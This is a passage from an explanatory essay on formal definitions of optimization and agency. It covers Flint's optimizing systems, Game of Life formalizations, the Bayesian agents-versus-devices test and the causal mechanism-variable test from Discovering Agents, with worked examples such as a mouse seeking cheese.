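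Flint treats the liver differently. A person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system because the person can overcome many obstacles. The liver is a necessary part of that system. But he holds that whether the liver is the part that optimizes need not have an answer, just as whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting need not have one.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

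Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties that come in degrees. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can undergo, and how severe they can be, without changing where it tends. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another street, but probably not if someone alters the memory holding its code.

Duality is the extent to which one can separate an engine of optimization from the thing it optimizes. A robot moving a vase has high duality, and a tree has none.

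A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to another part of the valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

Making a system more robust in one way can make it less robust in another. The robot that lifts a ball over barriers also makes the system vulnerable to a single flipped bit, which might disable the robot or reverse the sign of a calculation so that it carries the ball to the highest point. Flint suggests that changes like the sign reversal may point to something like agency, since they leave a system just as robust but aim it at a different target.

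### The definition in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to formalize these ideas in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules contain no boundary between agents and environments, so the game is a good place to test a definition that doesn't assume one.

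Krakovna and Kumar represent a candidate agent as a finite pattern p and its surroundings as another pattern c, the context. They write c(p) for the board that matches p on its live cells and the cells bordering them, and matches c everywhere else. Let P be a set of target boards and C a set of contexts. Then

p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) reaches a board in P.

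The basin of attraction is the largest such C. Disturbances are part of the starting board, such as a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) that will hit p after 50 steps. The definition does not directly cover someone changing a cell during the run.

Several of Flint's cases have counterparts in Conway's Game of Life. The block, a two-by-two square that never changes, resembles the bottle cap because it merely persists. The glider resembles the satellite because a collision can redirect it, and it does not return to its old path. The eater is a stationary pattern that destroys gliders arriving from the right direction and then returns to its original form. It resembles the ball in a valley because many starting boards end with only the eater left.

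Retargetability requires that, for each target in some set, a small change to the pattern p makes it robust for that target within the same set of contexts. A glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, meets this condition for the four quadrants of the board because rotating it aims it at a different quadrant. A pattern that works as a computer also meets it, because changing its input changes its output. But the computer is not robust in contexts where something alters its input, so Krakovna and Kumar suspect it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable.

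They first counted the empty board as an optimizing system because a stray live cell dies and leaves it empty again. They had to withdraw this example because a stray cell also dies in the empty space around any other finite pattern, so every finite pattern would have counted. One commenter was content with this result and compared it to a universe in which two distant planets are about to collide whatever people do on Earth. The commenter proposed splitting such a universe into causally independent parts and judging each separately.

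The definition is also useful only if P is small. For any pattern p, if P contains every board of the form c(p), then each run is in P before the first step. This makes p robust for P in all contexts, and the trivial-goal problem returns. Krakovna and Kumar consider measuring the size of P by counting its boards, counting live cells, or finding the length of the shortest program that describes P, but they do not choose among these. Counting boards would not work for their glider gun, which has infinitely many contexts and target boards.

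### Locating the agent

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Flint does not specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. They doubt that retargetability can settle this, because changing almost any variable in a causal model changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

Retargetability requires the altered system to converge on its new target as reliably as it did on the old one. Cutting a robot's power cable changes the outcome but doesn't meet this condition. A modified form of the objection still applies, however. Suppose a robot takes a vase to whichever shelf has a green sticker. Moving the sticker retargets the system, although the sticker is not part of the robot.

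Flint would say that it is a mistake to demand a boundary, as with the liver. That answer is reasonable for a tree, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which component of a data centre is pursuing a goal. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a set of definitions from a research group in agent foundations, distinguishes an optimizing system from an optimizer, which the system need not contain. If the system's states have locality, meaning that one can describe what is happening in a particular region, it may be possible to attribute the optimization to that region, which is then the optimizer. The group has not shown how to do this in general.

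The reviewer of Flint's essay thought that learning was also missing. An agent can steer many possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, the reviewer argued, bacteria optimize for infection and runaway global warming optimizes for heat, so a theory of "optimization risk" would group together dangers that need very different remedies. Flint does not claim that all optimizing systems are agents, but he does not say exactly what separates the two. *Defining optimization*, also from Dovetail, accepts that even simple attractors count as optimizers and reserves "agents" for the more interesting ones. Whether robust optimization requires the internal structure of an agent is an open problem. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) offered a loose framework for it but not yet a conjecture.

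### Measuring a small target

"Small" has a clear meaning when we can count equally important states. Otherwise it requires a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of states, and the choice of measure can change whether a system counts as an optimizing system. Suppose someone releases gas at one end of a sealed room. If we describe the gas by the share of it in the left half, that share moves from any starting value to a narrow band around 50 per cent, and returns there if a fan disturbs the gas. By this measure the room is an optimizing system. If we instead count arrangements of the molecules, almost all of them lie in that band, so the target is nearly as large as the basin. Flint uses the second kind of measure to conclude that the universe, as it moves toward maximum entropy, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

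Counting arrangements of particles causes trouble for Flint's positive examples. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C (2025) points out that the laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system never turn into the same one. In classical mechanics, a set of states also keeps its volume as it evolves (Liouville's theorem), so the whole basin of a closed system cannot flow into a smaller target set. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, its energy turns into heat, and the motions of molecules preserve information about where it started. If the target includes all the ways those molecules might be moving, it is at least as large as the basin.

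One solution is to measure only some of the variables, such as the ball's position. This fits Flint's examples, but it brings back part of the division he hoped to avoid between the thing optimized and everything else. Another solution is to let the system exchange energy with its surroundings so it can shed heat. Flint considers something similar. He notes that every sealed chamber eventually runs down, and suggests either assuming an external power source or asking only whether the system tends toward its target up to some time.

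Dovetail ranks the states and counts a system as optimizing if its trajectory goes up the ranking, which avoids the word "small". The definition also leaves out disturbance, and Dovetail lists robustness only as one measure of strength for systems that contain an optimizer. This definition is much more permissive. Billiard balls that are slowing down qualify if slower states rank higher, and any trajectory that never repeats a state qualifies if later states rank higher. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) has the user supply the ranking, and in the comments Altair acknowledges the problem of rankings made to fit the trajectory but considers it solved.

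A ranking alone is also not generally enough to determine which of two trajectories optimizes more strongly. *Order-theoretic optimization* says this typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure. Altair's draft uses one to score each state in bits, as Yudkowsky did, and subtracts the starting state's score from the final state's, so going from a 1-bit state to a 4-bit state counts as 3 bits of optimization. The result still depends on the baseline. In Altair's example, probes that land on a planet hidden by fog roll into its craters, which counts as many bits only if the observer did not expect craters.

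## A Bayesian test of agents against devices

Flint's target set and Altair's ranking come from whoever applies the definition. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead starts with a list of possible goals and a record of what a system did, and tests whether those goals predict the record better than mechanical descriptions do. The test puts a number on how well the intentional stance has to predict, which Dennett left open.

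In this test, a device is a system described by an input-output mapping, a rule that gives the probability of each output after each history of inputs and outputs. An agent is a system described by a utility function that it nearly maximises. Both descriptions can apply to the same object, so the test compares descriptions rather than sorting objects into two natural kinds. The observer must already know the system's boundary, meaning which outputs belong to the system and which inputs reach it.

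### Two mixtures

Let x be the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs. The observer rarely knows which device or which goal to consider, so each class is a weighted average, or mixture, of all its members:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x), over all devices d considered

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x), over all utility functions u considered

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d produces the outputs y when it receives x, and π_u(y | x) is the same probability for an agent with utility function u. The weights are prior probabilities and sum to 1 within each class. A description that predicts the outputs perfectly therefore adds little to the total probability for its class if the description's weight is tiny.

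Orseau and colleagues give the two classes a prior probability of 1/2 each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the behaviour came from an agent is then

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

This is the calculation from the heater example, with two whole classes in place of the thermostat and the coin-flipper.

### Agents that make mistakes

To find π_u, the observer works out which actions are best for u at each step, meaning those with the highest expected total of future utility, with later utility counting for less. A perfect maximiser would never take any other action, so one mistake would rule it out. Orseau and colleagues therefore assume that the agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε. If n actions are available and b of them are best, the probabilities are

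(1 − ε)/b for each best action, and ε/(n − b) for each of the others.

The observer doesn't know the error rate ε either, and averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Suppose the system acts T times and picks a best action T⁺ times. The average of (1 − ε)^T⁺ × ε^(T − T⁺) is 1/[(T + 1) C(T, T⁺)], where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. This gives the closed form

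π_u(y | x) = Π 1/b_k × Π 1/(n − b_k) × 1/[(T + 1) C(T, T⁺)],

where b_k is the number of best actions at step k, the first product covers the steps with a best action, and the second covers the rest.

For example, a system might choose among four actions at each of ten steps, with one action best for the goal each time. If it always picks the best action, its sequence of actions has a likelihood of 1/11 under that goal. With one mistake, the likelihood is 1/330. Random choice would produce any given sequence with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million, so even the sequence with one mistake is strong evidence for the goal over chance.

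Giving every ε equal weight includes agents that are nearly always wrong. If there are only two actions and one is better, a system that always picks the worse one has the same likelihood, 1/(T + 1), as a system that always picks the better one. Restricting ε to values below 1/2 would remove this odd result.

### The stone and the Go program

Orseau and colleagues first apply the idea informally. A falling stone could be an agent that wants to reach the ground, but this goal doesn't explain the shape of its path. Newton's laws predict the parabola directly, so the stone is better described as a device. They consider thermostats a borderline case.

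Their example of a clear agent is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This neural network proposes moves and plays well even without the program's search through future positions. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A purely reactive system can therefore count as an agent under this test, while Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search.

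The verdict on the stone is convincing, but the one on AlphaGo depends on how many moves are observed. A goal has to predict the moves as well as be short, and the network doesn't always play the best move. The list of weights is long, but it predicts every move exactly. Suppose the list takes ten million bits and predictions from the goal lose two bits per move. The goal gives the shorter total description at first, but after five million moves the list of weights does. The network would then count as a device, although its play hasn't changed.

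### Trials in a gridworld

The worked examples use a small grid maze. A triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and red, green, blue and magenta balloons, four in all. The experimenters chose its movements by hand and compared the two mixtures.

A device in this world reacts only to its last action and what lies in the next cell in that direction. Orseau and colleagues describe this as essentially a Markov model of order two. The cell can be empty, a wall or one of the four balloons, and there are four possible actions, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device mixture also includes rules with random elements. If the triangle has been in a context m times and taken a certain action k of those times, the mixture predicts that action with probability (k + 1)/(m + 4). The prediction starts at 1/4 and improves with repetition.

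An agent has one of four goals, each with weight 1/4. Reaching the right balloon is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0.

The results below give minus the natural logarithm of each mixture's likelihood, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Movement | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
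| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 99.999% |
| Straight on, turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 1 in 100 billion |
| Toward one balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 100% |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

(For the triangle that turns at walls, the paper reports a final difference of 17.24, but its own likelihoods differ by 25.46. Either figure makes an agent extremely improbable.)

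The wasteful route to the blue balloon gives odds of about 98,000 to 1 in favor of an agent, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so the triangle made many choices that the goal predicts but the device rules don't. The probability therefore measures how much evidence the record contains, not how efficiently the system pursues its goal.

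Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to say the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but they say it stops looking like an agent once one knows the simple rule that it turns when a wall is ahead. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't test this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

Another limit of the test is that it assumes one of the two classes explains the behaviour. On the random walk, a model that gave every action a probability of 1/4 would score 138.63, better than either mixture, so the 92 per cent probability for devices means only that devices fit the walk less badly than agents.

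People often change goals partway through an action, so Orseau and colleagues used a switching prior for the triangle that changed course. This prior lets the agent change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and adds at most ln(t + 1) nats to the loss of an agent that never switches. The method didn't combine well with the closed form, so they averaged over 50 fixed values of ε instead. The device mixture scores 64.49 on this path, where lower is better. The agent mixture scores 92.14 without switching and loses, but scores 30.30 with switching and wins. The verdict therefore depends on whether the observer thinks agents may change goals.

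Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the test to distinguish trained systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new surroundings from systems that are simply incompetent. Orseau ran the test for them on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, after the goal had moved, had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent. Paths that were random except where they met a memorised route had a probability of about 7 per cent. The test made the intended distinction, but the experimenters had constructed the paths to show it. Langosco and colleagues warn that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

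Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, still compare likelihoods, but without calculating them. They generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, found the best policy for random rewards in half of them, and picked a random policy in the rest. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from solving a problem, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p). The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which the random policies did more. The method still needs a prior over goals, because someone has to choose the distribution from which the rewards are drawn.

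### A device that contains an agent

The twenty-four contexts and four balloons are specific to one small maze. For a general test, Orseau and colleagues consider every device that a computer program can describe and give each one the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. This is a variant of Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which cannot be computed. Its advantage is that if some program of length ℓ describes the system correctly, the total log loss of the weighted mixture of these devices is at most ℓ bits higher than that program's, however long the record.

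But the prior covers all programs, including an interpreter that reads a utility function, works out the best actions and produces an agent's behaviour. Suppose the interpreter is c bits long. An agent whose utility function takes ℓ(u) bits is then also a device of c + ℓ(u) bits. If goals have weights 2^−ℓ(u), it follows that

M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^−c M_g(y | x),

so the odds of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1. With c = 10 the limit is 1,024 to 1, whatever the system does and however long anyone watches.

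If c is 1,000, the limit hardly matters, but c depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, the interpreter might take only a few bits, and then no behaviour could favour agents by much. Mathematicians who use universal priors usually tolerate this dependence, because one universal machine can simulate another by adding a prefix of fixed length, which matters less as evidence accumulates. Here, though, the fixed length c limits how much the evidence can favour agents, so accumulating more evidence doesn't make the choice of language matter less.

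The redescription also works in the other direction if the utility functions are unrestricted. Shah's construction turns any deterministic device into an agent whose goal is to produce exactly that device's outputs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a related theorem in a framework where an agent tries to maximise its chance of succeeding at least once. For every deterministic policy, some combination of goal and believed environment makes that policy the only optimal one. The proof uses a world in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. McGregor, who also worked on the 2018 test, presents this with his co-authors as a challenge for any attempt to detect agents from their behaviour.

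The theorem doesn't refute the Bayesian test, which can give contrived goals very low weights, but it does mean that only the weights can distinguish agents from devices. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead ask whether one can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs and its actions as rational given those beliefs and a goal. This avoids comparing predictions and removes the need for weights, but one system may have several consistent interpretations, and consistency alone doesn't rank them.

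Orseau and colleagues propose to fix this with a speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In the version in Filan, Hutter and Leike's *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), a program p of length |p| that takes t steps has the weight 2^(−|p|)/t, so each doubling of the running time halves the weight, a penalty of one bit. The time the interpreter spends planning now reduces its weight. If it tries every sequence of 20 moves, with four possible actions per move, it examines 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ sequences, for a penalty of at least 40 bits. The limit on the odds therefore rises as planning becomes harder, instead of staying fixed.

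This creates the opposite problem, because the agent mixture gets the best actions with no penalty for the time it takes to find them. Everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of each goal from 2^−ℓ(u) to 2^−2ℓ(u).

They don't derive the factor of two, and its effect depends on the speed prior. Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weights of 2^−2|p|/t. With those weights, the correction penalizes a bit of goal only as much as a bit of program, and only devices are penalized for computation time. With Filan and colleagues' weights, a bit of goal is penalized twice as much as a bit of program. In both cases the correction depends on the length of the goal, not on how hard the goal is to pursue. Winning at Go is a short goal that requires an enormous amount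 of planning, so the correction is smallest where agents benefit most from having no penalty on planning.

### Single choices and lucky rocks

A probability can be converted into a code length, so a class that predicts behaviour well also gives a short description of it. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the test as a claim that agents are systems whose behaviour can be compressed by stating an objective, and raise two objections.

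Very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress. If a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy is already about as short as a description can be. The device mixture gives a probability of 1/2 to whichever option the system picks, and so does any goal that favours one of the options, once the observer averages over ε. The probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at 1/2.

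That answer is reasonable after a single observed choice, but it doesn't help someone who needs to classify the system. Observing the system in varied situations provides more evidence. Suppose the ten correct actions in the earlier example all took place in different contexts. With no repeated context to learn from, the device mixture assigns them probability 1/4¹⁰. One of four goals predicts them all, so the agent mixture assigns at least 1/44, and the odds of an agent are about 24,000 to 1. The objection holds for isolated choices, but a simple goal can still be easy to detect if it applies in many contexts.

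The other objection concerns systems that are optimal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but Kenton and colleagues deny that it is an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They argue that the test may count the rock as an agent because the result depends only on what a system actually does.

Whether the test classifies the rock as a device depends on the priors. With weights based on description length, it should, because "stays put" is at least as short as any goal that explains why the rock stays. The gridworld formulas give a different result if the rock is modelled as a system with four possible actions, of which only staying put blocks the pipe, and blocking the pipe is one of four candidate goals. After the rock has stayed put for ten steps in the same context, the device mixture's likelihood is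 1/286 and the agent mixture's is about 1/44, which gives a probability of about 87 per cent that the rock is an agent. The agent mixture has the higher likelihood because it has to learn only an error rate, while the device mixture spreads its weight over many ways of dividing probability among four actions.

Observing the rock in a second pipe would correct this verdict. If the observer then watched it for ten steps in a wider pipe, where a different one of the four actions would stop the water, staying put would be a mistake every time. If no other goal on the list fit, the odds that the rock is an agent would fall below one in ten million. But the test does not require a second pipe, and the original ten steps contain no information about what the rock would do in one.

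## A causal test of whether a system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. This definition rules out the rock in the pipe. The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. For example, a firm sets a price because it expects that price to maximise profit, so it would probably set another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

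To find out whether a system meets this definition, one has to change its circumstances and see what it does, or know enough about it to work out what it would do.

### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not how. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which sets how the original variable depends on its direct causes. In a graph of someone driving, the mechanism for the car's direction is how it responds to the steering wheel, and the mechanism for the wheel's position is the driver's policy. If a mechanic reverses the steering and warns the driver, the driver's policy changes because the car's response to the wheel has changed.

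Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents break this assumption. The graph of the warned driver needs an arrow from the car's mechanism to the driver's. This arrow runs against the order of events, because the car responds only after the driver turns the wheel.

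*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from interventions made afterwards. Agents can take the first kind into account when they choose. Under the second kind, they keep their existing policies even if these no longer work well, like a driver whose steering reverses without warning. The paper models the first kind as a change to a mechanism variable and the second as a change to an ordinary variable.

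A mouse can't be told about a change in advance, but it can learn about it from experience. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest imagining many runs of the same situation, with the animal adapting only between runs. An intervention on a mechanism is a change that holds in every run, and experimenters observe its effect after the animal has finished learning. An intervention on an ordinary variable is a change in a single later run, so the animal has no chance to adapt to it.

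### The mouse on ice

The worked example has three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle. The mouse chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead:

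0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the best policy is to go right. More generally, let p be the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice flips when either p or q crosses one half.

The first algorithm looks for arrows. To find out whether one variable directly affects another, it holds every other variable fixed, mechanisms included, changes the first, and checks whether the second responds. It does this for every pair and at every setting of the rest, and a single response is enough for an arrow. It then runs further experiments to find what Kenton and colleagues call terminal edges, which mark the variables that an agent cares about for their own sake. The experiments that matter for the mouse are these:

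| Change that holds in every run | The mouse's policy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9 | Switches from right to left | Arrow from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's policy |
| The mouse slips with probability 0.75 instead of 0.25 | Switches from right to left | Arrow from the ice mechanism to the mouse's policy |
| The cheese is equally likely on either side, and then the ice changes | Stays the same | The arrow from the ice is not terminal |
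| The mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses, and then the cheese moves | Stays the same | The arrow from the cheese is terminal |

The third experiment makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The graph has nothing causally downstream of the cheese, so no similar experiment can show that the mouse wants the cheese for the sake of something else.

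The fourth experiment tests whether the mouse responds because of what its choice will bring about. Suppose we replace the mouse with a steel toy and put a magnet in the cheese dispenser. The toy moves toward the side that usually has the cheese, and changes direction when the dispenser moves. But it also does this when its direction no longer affects where it ends up, so the arrow from the cheese to the toy's policy isn't terminal. The test is demanding for animals, because a mouse that ran toward the cheese out of habit, even after long experience that its choice made no difference, would also fail.

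The second algorithm turns the results into a game graph, which labels each variable as a decision, a utility or neither. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Here D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent, so the algorithm finds one agent, which chooses a direction in order to get cheese. The algorithm doesn't require anyone to specify beforehand that the mouse is an agent or what it wants.

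### What the theorems guarantee

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct game graph if the real system is a game that meets five assumptions:

1. If we link each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects, every connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent, contains everything that belongs to that agent, and has at least one decision and one utility.
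2. Whatever the experimenters do to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation.
3. An agent breaks ties between equally good policies in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal edges leading into them.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof that every decision gets the right label starts from the first assumption, which guarantees a chain of causes from each decision to one of the agent's utilities. The fifth assumption lets experimenters make every variable along the chain copy the one before it, so that the agent gets 1 for one option and 0 for the other. The agent then chooses the option worth 1, by the second assumption, and switches when the experimenters swap the values, which reveals the arrow. If they then cut the decision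 off from its effects, all policies are equally good and the agent stops responding to the values, by the third assumption, so the arrow is terminal.

The other half of the result, that nothing else gets labelled as a decision, follows almost immediately from the fourth assumption. The procedure labels a variable as a decision when a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and the assumption is that only decisions have such edges. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments will find agents of the kind game theorists describe, but it isn't evidence that everything with a terminal edge should be called an agent.

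A third algorithm translates a game graph into a graph with mechanisms by drawing an arrow to a decision's mechanism from every mechanism that could matter to choosing well. One further theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, translating a game graph this way and then back recovers the original. Another shows that a round trip starting from a graph with mechanisms recovers the original only if that graph could have come from such a game and every mechanism that responds to another also has a terminal edge leading into it.

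The extra condition rules out some practical cases. Tom Everitt and others had proposed a content recommender that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, and argued from its game graph that it had no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers often fit such models to past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would then change, and so would the recommender's policy. The arrows between mechanisms show this dependence, but the game graph omits it.

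The first assumption also excludes cases worth covering. If a robot and a person share a single utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. If two agents each affect only the other's payoff, it can miss an agent. Without the assumptions, the test may still find decisions if the model includes something the agent cares about, the experimenters can change which policy is best, and the agent can respond. But it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

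### Rocks, frozen policies and their makers

The rock is not an agent, however well it blocks the water, because its mechanism is the same in every pipe and so no arrow leads into that mechanism. The mouse counts as an agent because it would go left if the cheese moved, even though it has only two options and a policy of always going right is too simple to be described more briefly by a goal. Kenton and colleagues' test therefore avoids both objections they raised against the Bayesian test.

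Less intuitively, an AI system that is frozen after training is generally not an agent on this definition, but the training process is. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns a policy by trial and error from a reward signal. Suppose it learns to steer a robot to a charging point, and its developers then freeze the policy. If someone swaps the wires to the left and right motors, the policy sends the same commands as before and the robot drives away from the charger. Retraining with the wires swapped would have produced a different policy. A thermostat is likewise not an agent, because it doesn't adapt, though its designers would have.

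Kenton and colleagues admit that having to examine how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Some accounts of biological function likewise rely on a trait's history of selection. By the same reasoning, a rock that a plumber chose because it fitted the pipe is part of an agent that includes the plumber, while an identical rock that rolled there is not.

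This is reasonable for explaining why the robot heads for the charger, but less helpful for predicting what the robot will do once deployed. The systems that Langosco and colleagues worry about keep competently pursuing an old goal in new surroundings precisely because they no longer adapt. The causal test can reveal what training shaped a policy to achieve, but it puts the deployed policy in the same category as the rock, since neither adapts.

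### The objection from labels

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the test's verdict depends on how someone draws the model. (Two of the four, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had also worked on the causal test.) In their version of the mouse example, without the ice, the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, runs to that side and gets it. An ordinary causal graph represents this with three variables, for the cheese's position, the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese. But the position also determines which move succeeds, so one could equally call it the mechanism that relates the move to the result. The procedure finds an agent in the graph with mechanisms and none in the graph without them, although the two are essentially the same causal model. They argue that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable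 a mechanism.

As written, Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm stops with an error if any variable lacks a mechanism, so it returns no result for the ordinary graph. To get a result, we have to add mechanisms and run the experiments. We could set up every run so that the mouse gets the cheese only by running away from where it sees it. If the mouse learns to do so, it is an agent in this graph too, and the two drawings agree. If it keeps running toward the cheese, we learn that it doesn't adapt to this change, which the original graph didn't show.

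Thinking in terms of repeated runs also helps distinguish mechanisms from ordinary variables. A mechanism stays fixed long enough for the system to adapt to it, while an ordinary variable can change from run to run, so which label applies is a matter of fact for a given experiment. The mouse in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* sees where the cheese is on each run, so the cheese's position is an ordinary variable and "run toward the cheese" is a single unchanging policy.

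However, the result depends on what we count as one run. Suppose the cheese changes sides every month and the mouse always learns the new side within a few days. If a run is one trip through the squares, each month brings a new mechanism, and the mouse adapts to it. If a run is a year, the monthly moves are ordinary events, and the mouse follows one fixed policy of searching where it last found cheese. To test that policy, we would need changes that lasted many years, and only a process that breeds mice could adapt to them. Similarly, a frozen neural network that adjusts to recent inputs is carrying out a fixed policy if we treat those inputs as part of a run, but adapting if we treat them as the start of a new situation.

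Kenton and colleagues could accept this, because they hold that labels depend on which variables a model includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the model omits only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits only the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. They say the full model and the one without the blueprint don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism is the rule for turning a blueprint into an instrument in the full model, but is which instrument gets built when the blueprint is omitted.

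The same answer works for the mouse. Moving the cheese changes the policy "run right" but not the policy "run toward the cheese". The two drawings concern different policies, so they don't contradict each other. But this means we can't say whether the mouse is an agent until someone has chosen the variables and the length of a run. Kenton and colleagues limit the choice by requiring a clear way to measure and intervene on every variable, including the mechanisms, but this still allows more than one model of the same mouse.

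### Later versions

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, keep mechanism variables but make agency relative to a choice of utility function and standard of rationality. The standard is usually that the system's policy is the best response to all the other mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is an agent, relative to these choices, if it meets the standard whatever the other mechanisms are.

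The trivial-goal problem then returns, because every policy is a best response for a system that is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock, whose behaviour never varies, but not the steel toy. The toy's policy changes when the magnet moves, and any change is rational under a constant utility function, so the toy is a non-trivial agent with no preferences. The fourth experiment on the mouse excludes such cases, but the newer definition has no equivalent, so it would have to rule out constant utility functions separately.

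The newer framework does better with systems made of several parts. An actor-critic program has a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which chooses the action with the highest prediction. The procedure from *Discovering Agents* finds two agents here, one that aims at high predictions and one that aims at accurate predictions. Neither aims at reward, though the program as a whole seems to. Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser graph that leaves out the critic and contains one agent aiming at reward. They said that both graphs were accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that corresponding interventions on the two models have corresponding results. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a whole can't be a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms of its parts never respond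 to anything. The framework still doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms, because it starts from a model that already specifies them.

MacDermott and colleagues instead do without mechanism variables, and measure the degree of goal-directedness rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. In the causal test, one change of policy in one arrangement of the world can be enough for an arrow, so a mouse that adapts only in extreme conditions may get the same label as one that adapts to everything. But they concede that their own measure scores behaviour in the circumstances that actually arise, where a goal may predict behaviour well only because it happens to coincide with the real one. The causal test was designed to avoid this problem. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure to behaviour under interventions might solve it, but leave this to future work.

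## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, scores how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that every available action is equally likely. Orseau and colleagues also compare predictions, but they compare goal-based predictions with those of a large class of mechanical rules that adjust to the observed data.

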